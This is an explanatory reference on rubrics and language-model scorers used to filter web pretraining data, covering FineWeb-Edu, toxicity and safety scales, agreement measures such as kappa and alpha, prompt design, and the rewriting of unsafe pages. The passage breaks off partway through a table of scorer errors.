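# Rubrics for scoring web documents on values, ethics and depictions of AI

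## What is a document rubric, and why score web pages for more than toxicity?

A document rubric is a set of written instructions for judging one property of a text. It names the property, sets a scale, and defines each point on the scale with a description or example, called an anchor. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Developers of language models now use rubrics to sort the web pages they train their models on, and another language model usually does the scoring.

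Those pages make up most of the pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns to predict the next word. Developers measure its size in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The Korean company SKT trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is an open collection of 24 trillion. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that a person could not read that much in several lifetimes. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, reading the A.X K2 corpus would take one person about 47,000 years.

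So developers read samples and use rules to filter the rest. The early rules were mechanical. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) recounts that C4, a corpus from a 2019 crawl of the web, excluded any page that contained a curly bracket or the filler text "lorem ipsum". Rules like these catch stray code and broken pages, but they cannot distinguish a careful lesson from a grammatical sales pitch. Making that distinction requires a written description of what counts as a careful lesson.

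### From rubric to filter

The usual pipeline dates from 2024, when the team behind FineWeb, an open web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, released a filtered version called FineWeb-Edu. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) calls this pipeline the dominant approach to model-based filtering since then. It starts with a rubric, which for FineWeb-Edu scores educational value from 0 to 5. A page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, another for covering educational material in a superficial or disorganised way, and a third for introducing key concepts from a school curriculum. The scale continues up to five points for a page perfectly suited to classroom use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the same wording, adding only information about the page's language.

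Next, a strong model, called the language-model scorer, applies the rubric to a sample of pages. The FineWeb team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, score 460,000 random pages. Running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team trained a distilled classifier, a small model that imitates the scorer's labels. In their classifier, an embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and held back 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb then took 6,000 hours of H100 processor time.

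In the last step, the team kept only pages with a score of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original. At that threshold the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the held-back pages. F1 combines precision, the share of pages the classifier scored 3 or more that Llama 3 did too, with recall, the share of pages Llama 3 scored 3 or more that the classifier also found. The figure therefore measures how well the classifier agrees with Llama 3, not whether Llama 3's scores were right.

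The copying can also go on for more than one round. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish pipeline in which a language model scored about 6,000 documents against a 0-to-5 rubric. A mid-sized classifier trained on those scores matched them exactly 70.7% of the time but was too slow for production, so a much simpler classifier was trained on some 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions. The simpler classifier ran about ninety times faster and agreed with the mid-sized one on 94.4% of the documents in a fresh batch, but that figure doesn't measure how well it agreed with the original language model.

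Idahl and colleagues raise a different objection, that a single score combines several properties. A closely reasoned legal analysis may get a low educational score because it does not teach, while a page with a high score may be out of date or full of marketing. Their models label each document for 18 properties, and they have released labels for over three billion documents. One of the 18 properties is content safety, but there is no separate label for whether the author approves of what the text describes.

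### What developers do with a score

The simplest use of scores is to remove pages, as FineWeb-Edu does. Developers can also repeat the pages they prefer. In the Dolma 3 mix, the corpus behind the open Olmo models, documents favoured for quality appear between two and seven times. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept those repeats when they built on the mix in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

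Rewriting keeps the information in a page and changes the framing. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored pages for safety from 0 to 5 and had a model rewrite unsafe ones to add context. A web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers also tagged unsafe text by inserting a special marker at random points, so that the model being trained would learn to associate the two. When the trained model writes, the software can drop continuations after which the marker becomes likely.

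Minder and colleagues kept the original pages and had a model insert a short first-person reflection on the values at stake into each one. They did this for every document with a safety score of 3 or more, and for a random set of harmless documents of equal total length. The reflections averaged 53 tokens across 51.4 million documents.

Different mistakes matter for different uses, so a score that is good enough for one purpose may be unfit for another. If a developer removes flagged pages, every false alarm discards a harmless page. If the developer adds commentary to them instead, a false alarm only adds one needless sentence to a harmless page, whereas a missed page gets no commentary. Minder and colleagues accepted many false alarms for this reason.

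### Two documents that a toxicity score gets wrong

For years, Perspective API was the standard tool for judging harm in text. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened the free service in 2017 and will shut it down on December 31, 2026. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Perspective API's *How it Works* defines as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw intended it for comment sections, but researchers have also used it to filter training text for language models. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 29 in which researchers used it for such filtering.

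Consider two invented documents. One comes from a guide to caring for elderly parents:

> When your mother moves in, please be sparing with your attention. If she calls out at night, it is best to wait until morning. If she complains of hunger, a missed supper will gently teach her to ask for less.

The other comes from a local history, with "hill-rats" standing in for a real ethnic slur:

> The militia reached the village at dawn and shot 212 people by the river. Survivors told the tribunal that the men shouted "vermin" and "filthy hill-rats" as they fired. The court found no excuse for the killings, and the town keeps the date as a day of mourning.

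A toxicity score would very probably pass the care guide and flag the history. Nothing in the guide is rude. The history contains abuse, and attributing it to the killers makes little difference to the score. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured an error of this kind on counterspeech, replies that repeat a hateful claim in order to rebut it. Perspective's toxicity score mislabelled 20% of the rebuttals as hateful and missed about 37% of the hateful statements.

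Long web pages add to the problem because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, as Hartmann and colleagues report. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) got round the limit by splitting pages into 500-character pieces and taking the highest score. With this method, one quoted sentence can set the score for a whole chapter of history. Even so, on pages labelled by two experts, Perspective found only 51% of the toxic ones, partly because its training had centred on hate, sexual content and bias, while the test pages also included conspiracy theories and advice on self-harm.

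Some kind of value score would rate both invented documents correctly. Such a score measures a whole document's moral content, how responsibly it treats a dangerous subject, its honesty, or how it portrays AI. Developers have run rubrics for educational value and safety over entire corpora. Most rubrics for the other properties come from research on news, social media or arguments, and have not yet been run at that scale.

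### Presence, depiction and endorsement

A high score for "cruelty" could mean that the topic is present, that the text depicts cruel conduct, or that the author endorses it. A statute defining elder abuse contains the topic but neither depicts nor endorses cruelty. The massacre history depicts cruelty, and its author clearly condemns it. The care guide endorses neglect without depicting any. Endorsement is therefore not just a more severe form of depiction, and a rubric with a single scale from "none" to "severe" has no proper place for the guide. A text's stance is what its author endorses or condemns.

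Two recent schemes distinguish text that discusses a harm from text that promotes it. Mendu and colleagues label pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic, where Topical covers news reports and academic discussion of a harm and Toxic covers its promotion. Minder and colleagues instruct their commentary model to look for harmful themes and then decide whether the text endorses, normalises or teaches the harm, or only reports it. The model comments on both kinds of text, but in a different tone for each.

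Mendu and colleagues estimated that Toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined, and Topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. A developer who filters by topic would remove suicide-prevention pages along with pages that romanticise suicide.

However, a document's stance is harder to judge than its topic. Philosophers have long distinguished using a word from mentioning it, as in quotation. When Gligorić and colleagues tested models on this distinction, GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Mendu and colleagues found the same problem with their scorer, which did worse on hate and violence than on sexual content. They attribute this to pages that only report a hateful incident. When they trained a distilled classifier on the scorer's labels, most of its false positives were also pages of this kind.

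### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scoring the same document again gives the same result. Perspective was unreliable in a way its users could not see, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts, with the text unchanged, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

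Construct validity is how far a score measures the property in its name and not something else, such as writing style. A score can be perfectly reliable without it. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-read 975 pages to which the safety classifier had given its worst score, a 5. The stronger model confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and put 61% at 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were spam, source code, domain-registration records and the safety sheets that come with chemicals. The classifier would presumably give those sheets a 5 on every run. (The audit rests on another model's reading, of course, but a safety sheet is not a close call.)

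Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome, in this case the behaviour of a model trained on the scored documents. The FineWeb team tested this directly by training a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for a model trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%.

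Predictive validity may be all that a quality score needs. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for training, which is a stand-in for benchmark results and not a merit of the document. Predictive validity is less likely to be enough for a value score, because labeling a page "cruel" makes a claim about the page, whatever its effect on the model. The outcome to predict is also different, because a value score concerns the model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests the hypothesis that text about AI systems shapes how a model trained on it behaves.

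### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check reliability by having two annotators, human or machine, apply the rubric to the same documents. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of documents to which both give the same label. It flatters rubrics for rare properties. Suppose two annotators mark 100 documents for whether the author endorses cruelty:

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
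|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: yes** | 5 | 5 |
| **Annotator A: no** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 documents, so agreement is 0.90. But each of them says "no" 90 times in 100, and two people who did that at random would agree very often. Both would say "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that could be had beyond chance:

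kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If B had marked every document "no", agreement with A would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0. If the property were common, with 45 joint "yes" and 45 joint "no", the same agreement of 0.90 would give a kappa of 0.80. In a web corpus, the properties being scored are usually rare. Only 4.7% of the distinct documents that Minder and colleagues scored for safety reached the threshold of 3, even though their classifier flags too many documents.

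Kappa in this form takes two annotators who label everything, and it counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 0 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On an ordered scale, alpha gives more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart. With yes-or-no labels there is only one distance, and alpha comes out close to kappa. In the example above, observed disagreement is 0.10. The two annotators gave 20 "yes" and 180 "no" labels in total, and two labels drawn at random from those 200 differ with probability 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45.

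The two experts who labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.77. Minder and colleagues report a kappa of 0.55 and raw agreement of about 80% between a model and human reviewers who accepted or rejected the inserted reflections. Raw agreement was lower than in the worked example, but kappa was higher because acceptances and rejections were more evenly balanced. They also found that rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13, so they did not pursue small improvements.

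## How is a scoring prompt for documents written?

A scoring prompt gives a language model the written instructions that annotators need in order to agree about a document. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used one-page prompts to score training text for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The rubric that Idahl and colleagues wrote for their 18 properties is about 8,000 words long. Both teams had to answer the same questions, starting with what to score and how much text to score at once.

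### The property and the unit

A scorer can't rely on a property's name to know what to reward. Zhuang and colleagues use "professionalism" to mean the expertise a reader needs to understand the text, so a courteous business letter scores low and a badly typed physics paper scores high. Their professionalism prompt excludes style, grammar and spelling from the judgement. All four of their prompts also exclude the text's language, its length, and any placeholders that hide personal data.

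Exclusions matter because a scorer tends to reward features that usually accompany the property it is meant to measure. *The FineWeb Datasets* told its scorer to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. Everyone who has since reused the prompt has also adopted that definition of "educational". *Introspective X Training* (2026) also applied its rubric for general text quality to code. Models trained on the higher-scoring code did not consistently perform better, perhaps because the rubric rewarded tidy boilerplate.

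Idahl and colleagues kept a property only if it supported a filtering decision of its own and did not duplicate another property. By that test, a rubric should score depicting cruelty and endorsing it as separate properties.

The unit scored can be a sentence, a chunk of a few hundred words or a whole page. Short units show where a problem lies, but they separate quotations from the sentences that condemn them. If the massacre history from the previous section were split into chunks, the abuse would be in one chunk and the court's verdict on it in another. Scoring the whole page keeps the two together, but the rubric then needs a rule for a page that is harmless except for one paragraph.

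Document length is less of an obstacle than it was for Perspective. In SlimPajama, the corpus that Zhuang and colleagues scored, the median document has about 610 tokens and 95% have fewer than 4,000. Their distilled classifiers accept up to 4,096 tokens, so they can process nearly every document in full. The longest 1% of documents exceed 12,500 tokens, and the classifiers process only part of each.

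### The scale

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how the choice of scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, affects the scores language models give. They had five models score 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which differed in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed fractions, and in whether they included negative numbers. They converted every score to a number between 0 and 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

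Such a change shifted scores by about 0.10 on average and moved roughly 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. The share that moved was 29 to 40% for toxicity, 13 to 15% for political leaning and 8 to 10% for sentiment.

Unlike the other two properties, toxicity runs from absent to strong rather than between two opposites. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although it is the midpoint. A mildly rude comment might then get +2, which converts to 0.7 and counts as extremely toxic. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same comment might get 4, which converts to 0.4 and counts as moderately toxic. For such properties, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers, where the lowest score means the property is absent.

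Value scores cover some properties that range from none to a great deal, such as the amount of cruelty on a page, and others that have two opposite ends, such as the author's stance. A scale with negative numbers makes sense for stance, which runs from condemnation through neutrality to approval.

Jo and colleagues also tried adding a rubric that broke each property into parts for the model to score first. It made almost no difference to how far scores moved when the scale changed. The instability apparently arises when a model turns its judgement into a number, and describing the property more fully does not fix that. Scores for whole web pages may behave differently from scores for sentences and comments. Even so, a developer who keeps pages scoring at least 3 on a 0-to-5 scale might keep different ones with a cutoff of 6 out of 10.

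### Anchors and examples

Some anchors describe things a reader can check. In the rubric by Idahl and colleagues, a page is "mostly content" if 70 to 89% of it is meaningful text rather than menus or buttons, and "good" writing may have one or two typos per section. Other anchors rely on adjectives. Zhuang and colleagues give the third point for reasoning to a "good level" of complexity and the fourth to a "high level", with a few illustrations of each. Two careful readers could disagree about what those words mean.

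The scores in that case have a strange distribution. The distilled classifier for reasoning gave 55% of documents a 1, 21% a 2, about 3% a 3, about 3% a 4, and 14% a 5. The web may have few pages of middling reasoning, but it seems at least as likely that the scorer that labeled the classifier's training data could not distinguish the upper anchors and defaulted to 5.

Examples help most at the boundary between two levels. Idahl and colleagues rate a bare answer to a mathematics problem as "minimal" reasoning, and the same solution with its intermediate equations as "analytical". They also rate any text with at least five words such as "therefore" or "hence" per thousand tokens as "explanatory" or higher. This rule makes annotation more consistent, but it would also raise the rating of a bad argument with plenty of connectives.

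A prompt can also include complete sample documents with their scores, which is called few-shot prompting. Jo and colleagues left samples out of their experiment because the choice and order of samples would have added more variation. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, compared few-shot prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model reason before it answers. They tested both kinds in Romanian and English on a range of models, and chose a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with a chain-of-thought prompt in Romanian. Their test set had 50 texts they had labelled themselves and 50 translated texts that kept the educational scores from FineWeb-Edu's own classifier. They then annotated more than a million documents.

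### The output, and where the reasons go

A program has to read the scores, so the output needs a fixed format. Zhuang and colleagues have the scorer write a justification of up to 100 words, then the name of the property and the total. Idahl and colleagues use JSON, a standard format of named fields, and nearly every property takes its value from a fixed list. Their software blocks any other output, so they never have to repair malformed answers.

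The order of the fields matters because a language model writes from left to right, and its written reasons can influence the score only if they come before it. Both Zhuang and colleagues and *Introspective X Training* put the reasoning first. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the judge's notes last, after a series of yes-or-no verdicts and a quality score, although the verdicts can still inform the score.

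The evidence that reasoning improves scores is modest. Negoiță and colleagues found it useful for their chosen model, and Jo and colleagues report that more reasoning made open models slightly less sensitive to the scale. Jo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chain-of-thought prompts helped little on subjective tasks, and most value scores are subjective. Idahl and colleagues leave out reasons. Their largest model annotates 27 documents per second on one H100 processor and writes about 144 tokens for each, so a 100-word justification would nearly double its output.

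### Long, broken and irrelevant pages

When software cuts a long page to fit the scorer's input, the page stops mid-sentence, and a scorer may mistake this for bad writing. Idahl and colleagues therefore mark the cut with a special symbol and tell the scorer to disregard the cutoff. Zhuang and colleagues also mark the cut with a symbol, but tell the scorer to treat it as an ending the author chose.

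The rubric by Idahl and colleagues has a separate property for damage from other causes, with four levels from "complete" to "severely degraded". Another property records how much of the page is navigation. The scorer annotates error pages and corrupted text like any other document, so a developer can remove them later without confusing them with bad writing. A value rubric needs a similar way to identify pages with no moral stance, such as a list of part numbers. If the scorer can only give these pages a 0, they will be grouped with pages that treat a painful subject neutrally.

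Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters on commercial models sometimes refused problematic documents, and they annotated a small number of these by hand. These refusals leave a serious gap in a value score, because the missing labels will cluster among the pages the score is meant to find.

### Points that add up

A rubric usually covers several considerations, and its form determines how the model combines them into one result. The FineWeb team tried several forms for its educational score and found that additive points worked best. It attributes this to the model being able to assess each criterion and build up the score step by step, instead of choosing among fixed categories.

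The wording of the prompt only partly fits this explanation. In the summary by Negoiță and colleagues, a page gets the second point if it is superficial or disorganised, and the fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter with exercises. A page that gets the fourth point is neither of those things, so on a literal reading it doesn't get the second. The scorer has to treat the points as successive levels, so that a page that reaches the fourth also gets the second.

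Zhuang and colleagues also describe their system as additive, and the same problem is plainer there. The first point for professionalism goes to relatively simple text, and the fifth to text that is largely inaccessible to outsiders. For cleanliness, the prompt announces that points accumulate and then defines each score from 1 to 5 separately. (It also promises four criteria and lists three.)

A scale that really adds points has the weakness that Idahl and colleagues see in any single score. With five yes-or-no criteria, for example, a document can score 3 in ten ways, and the score doesn't show which criteria it met. Strength on one criterion also makes up for failure on another, which may be acceptable for educational value but is much less so for conduct.

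### The highest level that applies

In some prompts, the scorer reads a list of descriptions from the top and stops at the first one that fits. Idahl and colleagues include a short decision tree like this for educational value. A page with explicit learning goals or a syllabus is "high". Failing that, step-by-step instructions with examples or exercises make it "moderate", and explanations meant to teach the basics make it "basic". Any minor instructional element makes it "minimal", and everything else is "none". The 0-to-5 safety scale of Maini and colleagues also has levels ordered by severity.

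This form is quick and avoids the contradictions of a half-additive prompt, but one feature can decide the result. For example, a course catalogue that prints a syllabus but contains no teaching material would count as "high" if the scorer followed the tree literally.

Scoring by level also assumes that the property varies along a single scale. The same rubric's levels for content safety are "safe", "mild concerns", "not safe for work", "harmful" and "illegal". Graphic medical descriptions count as "not safe for work" and self-harm content as "harmful", but the two differ in kind rather than degree.

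### Typed categories on many properties

The scheme by Idahl and colleagues keeps most of its answers separate, which preserves details that a total score would hide. Eleven of the 18 properties are ordered scales, five allow several labels at once, one is yes-or-no, and one is a one-sentence summary. When the team annotated documents from the top quality tier of Nemotron-CC, a large English web corpus, it found that some were heavily biased towards marketing and others contained little information.

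The full prompt has about 14,000 tokens because it contains so many definitions. The team also tried an 800-token version with general-purpose models, which did consistently worse with it. The team's own models need only the short version because they learned the rubric in training. The largest of them, with 4 billion parameters, reached an overall agreement score of 0.779 with Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied all the reference labels. The team had not checked the labels against human judgments or tested whether filtering with them produces a better model.

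With typed categories, somebody still has to decide which pages to keep. Idahl and colleagues leave this to the developer, who might ask for deep reasoning, little marketing and no personal data. Zhuang and colleagues derived the decision from data. They combined 25 scores, including their own four, as a weighted sum, and found the weights in these steps:

1. Draw random weights, select the documents with the highest weighted sums, and train a small model on them.
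2. Measure how well that model predicts a held-out set of text.
3. Repeat with new weights, and fit a regression that predicts the result from the weights.
4. Search for the weights with the best predicted result.

An existing score for educational value received the largest weight, 5.6%, while cleanliness received 1.2% and writing style 0.05%. The team then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion selected tokens each. Models trained on data selected with all 25 scores averaged 47.0% accuracy on standard tests, compared with 43.8% for random selection and 46.2% for the best single score. The team's own four dimensions together reached 46.4%, only 0.2 percentage points above the best single score.

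This method needs a measurable outcome to optimise. Predicting held-out text is a reasonable outcome for scoring quality, but it has no obvious bearing on how to weigh honesty against compassion. Anyone developing value scores would first have to choose an outcome.

### Checklists

In a checklist, one failed check rejects the document. Zhao and colleagues use one to filter synthetic documents for a training stage between pretraining and the final tuning of a model. For each of about 185,000 user requests, the model in training writes a short reference document under seven headings, such as "Relevant knowledge" and "Possible consequences". Another model, Qwen3-32B, then judges the document on eight points:

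- All seven sections are present and in order.
- The task is phrased correctly.
- The document cites concrete facts.
- The constraints on the answer are concrete.
- The consequences are concrete and suit the request.
- The document describes what an ideal answer would look like.
- It explains how a reader could check its facts.
- It does not mention the source material behind it.

To be accepted, a document must pass all eight checks, be consistent with itself, and score at least 4 out of 5 for quality.

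In the first round, about 77% of documents reached the quality score, but only 60.9% passed the checks. So at least 16% of the documents, or some 30,000, failed a check even though the judge rated them good. Small errors add up across the checks. If each of eight checks independently failed 3% of good documents, the checklist would reject about 22% of them.

A checklist also misses problems that none of its checks cover. A document about a harmful request should state a principled refusal under "Core goal", but none of the eight checks covers the content of that section. One sample document that Zhao and colleagues print is about the request "How do I give someone bruises?" Its "Core goal" section describes the aim of enabling physical harm, and the refusal comes only later.

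Zhao and colleagues can use a strict filter because the model retries each rejected document up to three times, with the judge's criticism in its instructions. Almost every request ends with an accepted document. A rejected web page can't be regenerated this way. The high final acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, since some documents may have passed only because the model made several attempts.

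### One document under two forms

Suppose the care guide from the previous section were part of a longer page. The page explains how to help a frail parent out of bed, gives the steps in order, warns about falls, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. It then advises the reader to respond to complaints of hunger with a missed supper. An invented rubric with five criteria gives these results:

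| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Covers a real care task | Yes |
| Gives usable steps | Yes |
| Warns about the main risks | Yes |
| Explains when to call a doctor | Yes |
| Recommends nothing that neglects the person | No |
| **Result with additive points** | **4 out of 5, kept at a threshold of 3** |
| **Result with a checklist** | **Rejected** |

The checklist correctly rejects this page, but it would also reject a kind and sensible guide whose only fault is not mentioning doctors. Adding up points doesn't separate the two guides either, because both get 4. Both forms treat a missing piece of advice and a recommendation to withhold food as equal faults. To separate the guides, the rubric has to add up the ordinary criteria and reject a page outright only if it fails the last one.

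### Revising a rubric against human reviews

Minder and colleagues built a rubric of this mixed kind. It scores a model's short reflections on documents, not the documents themselves. Reviewers rate each reflection from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, grounding in the team's written list of values (its constitution), and voice. A model judge uses the same scales and accepts a reflection if its scores average at least 4 and none is 2 or below. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 therefore fail despite averaging 4.25. If the text is harmful and the reflection cites no article of the constitution, grounding drops to the bottom of the scale. A stock opening phrase caps the affected dimensions at 3.

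To calibrate the judge, the team sampled documents from all six safety levels and had models write reflections on them. Six reviewers, all co-authors, then completed 120 reviews of 83 reflections. Each review contained the four scores, a direct verdict to accept or reject, and notes. When the reviewers later discussed a reflection and reached a conclusion that contradicted an individual review, the team used the conclusion from the discussion. The team held out a quarter of the documents for validation.

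It then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times, using an AI agent to propose changes and test them on reviewed and new reflections. The researchers read the judge's reasoning alongside the reviewers' notes and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason, which they could not have done if the judge had returned only numbers. Once satisfied, they froze the judge and used it to compare candidate models for writing the reflections.

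Over these revisions kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with peaks up to 0.62. The gain of 0.18 is not much larger than the swing of about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the team tested one change at a time. With 120 reviews, sampling error alone makes the 80% agreement uncertain by roughly 7 percentage points either way. The reviewers were also still adding reviews while the guidelines changed, and Minder and colleagues call the figures illustrative. The judge probably improved, but by an uncertain amount, and it was measured against the shared opinion of six colleagues.

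*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses a similar procedure for judging whether documents answer a search query. A coding agent edited the criteria to bring a model's answers closer to two authors' judgements on 300 documents. The team withheld its outside annotators' labels and three whole test collections from this process so that it could test the final wording on data that had not influenced it. The team did not save the prompt file for several sets of scores, so the paper does not claim that the printed prompt is exactly the one that produced them.

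For scoring research texts, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) recommends averaging the scores from several prompt wordings rather than looking for the best one, because the best prompt for one model can be a poor one for another. In the most extreme case, the correlation with the target scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.446 depending on the prompt design. Telling some models that the text was incomplete made their scores worse, so it would be wise to test a truncation rule on the chosen scorer before scoring the whole corpus.

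## How can a rubric reward responsible writing about dangerous subjects?

A leaflet that helps people through suicidal thoughts may mention suicide as often as a forum post that glamorises it. To reward the leaflet, a rubric has to score how a page treats its subject, not only what the subject is. The safety rubric by Maini and colleagues is a useful test of how hard this is, because they used its scores to sort about 600 billion tokens of real training text. The rubric mainly measures whether a page suits a general audience.

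### The safety scale, level by level

Higher scores mean less safe text. The scorer gives a page the highest level that applies and does not add points up.

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, violence, adult themes or references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Mild profanity; non-explicit references to alcohol or romance; casual mentions of stress |
| 2 | Minor insults or sarcasm; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a professional's endorsement or a disclaimer; brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy |
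| 3 | Insults or stereotypes about social groups; non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Strong profanity or slurs; detailed advice that could lead to harm; extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories or detailed references to illegal activity; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats or calls to action against people; graphic adult content involving illegal activity; promotion of harmful acts or instructions for them; disclosure of personal data without consent |

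Each level also has a line on suitability, ranging from "all audiences, including children" at 0 to unsuitable for any public platform at 5. These lines explain some anchors that would otherwise seem odd. A parish newsletter gets a 2 because it mentions religion, and a blogger's tip about savings accounts also gets a 2. A school would want to know about both, but neither is unsafe in the sense that matters for training a model.

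The anchors up to level 3 mostly describe subjects and vocabulary. The author's stance starts to matter at level 4, which includes "encouraging" self-harm, and at level 5, which includes promoting harmful acts. But level 4 also lists conspiracy theories as a theme, without separating pages that spread them from pages that debunk them. The rubric also penalizes detail. A brief mention of a crime gets a 3 and a detailed reference to illegal activity gets a 4, so a careful court report can score worse than a two-line news item about the same fraud.

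The scale has no level for good educational framing. The closest it comes is level 2, where a disclaimer can excuse mild advice. A suicide-prevention leaflet mentions self-harm, so on a literal reading it can score no better than 3, the same as a page that insults an ethnic group without aggressive intent.

The prompt's one worked example is a sentence whose author thinks "we should overthrow the government" because its members are corrupt. It gets a 4 for expressing extremist beliefs and advocating something illegal, and the American Declaration of Independence would get a 4 for the same reasons.

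This rubric handles the two invented documents from the start of this reference no better than a toxicity score does. The massacre history contains slurs aimed at a group, which is a level 4 anchor with no exception for quotation. The guide that recommends withholding supper from an elderly mother could pass as mild medical advice and get a 2. A perceptive scorer might give it a 4 for encouraging "other dangerous actions", but nothing in the rubric directs scorers to consider neglect.

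### The Duluth postcard

The page about the 1920 lynchings has a short caption that gives the place and year, describes the bodies of three Black victims in one sentence, and adds that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. The rest of the page is an image count, an empty comment section and an invitation to register.

Maini and colleagues do not report a score for this page. It best fits the anchor for a 3, which covers a brief mention of a crime or a depiction of moderate violence, but a scorer who found the description of the bodies detailed could justify a 4. The pipeline rewrites pages that score 1 to 3 with added context, so a 3 would turn the caption into a history lesson. It turns pages that score 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, and then turns the dialogue into a short article with a moral lesson. A 4 would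 therefore require the model to invent an improper request from a museum-like caption. Little of the history is likely to survive, because the instructions for the final article call for a focus on the ethical principle.

For the rewriting, the software picks a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk between friends or a children's video. The Duluth page became a conversation between a parent and a child. The full templates make much the same demands:

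- Keep all the core ideas of the original.
- Explain next to each sensitive idea why it is sensitive.
- Write every sentence so that it is safe even out of context.
- End on a constructive note (in every full template except the textbook one).

These demands amount to a definition of responsible treatment, which oddly appears here and not in the scoring prompt. The pipeline therefore applies a standard of good framing to the pages it writes but has no way to identify good framing in pages that other people wrote. If the scorer read the finished conversation about Duluth, it could assign another 3 because the conversation mentions a crime. To check the rewrites, Maini and colleagues counted phrases associated with harm, such as "mob lynching", and found fewer of them than in the original pages. This count can't measure how well a text explains a danger, and they note that it should not fall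 to zero, since such a text has to name the danger.

The team arrived at these requirements by trial and error. Early on, they asked the model for a summary that avoided explicit details, and it left out critical facts. They then asked for a disclaimer and an educational tone, but the resulting texts were wordy and still omitted key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud to young students worked best.

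In the Duluth rewrite, the parent calls lynching a painful part of the country's history and connects it with racism, neither of which the caption does. But in the opening that Maini and colleagues print, the parent blames the killings partly on "a lack of understanding", and nobody mentions the souvenir trade, the most telling fact in the caption. The child also describes people hanging from trees, which the caption does not mention. Requiring every sentence to be safe on its own probably encourages vague explanations like the parent's. That rule makes it hard to state plainly what a mob did and why its members thought it right, as good history books often do. Because every template addresses children of about twelve, the method also can't produce an account that an adult reader would call responsible.

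### What went wrong with the scorers

Before scoring the corpus, the team tried several small models on 128 random web pages. The Llama models broke the required output format about a quarter of the time. The team fixed this by writing the start of each answer in the correct format, which left the model no room to reason first. The prompt's format also puts the score before the reason, so the reason can't influence the score.

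With the format repaired, a worse problem appeared. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both human reviewers and the reference model, GPT-4o-mini, had scored 0. Three of the printed errors, one of them from a small Qwen model, give an idea of the quality:

| Page | Scorer | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
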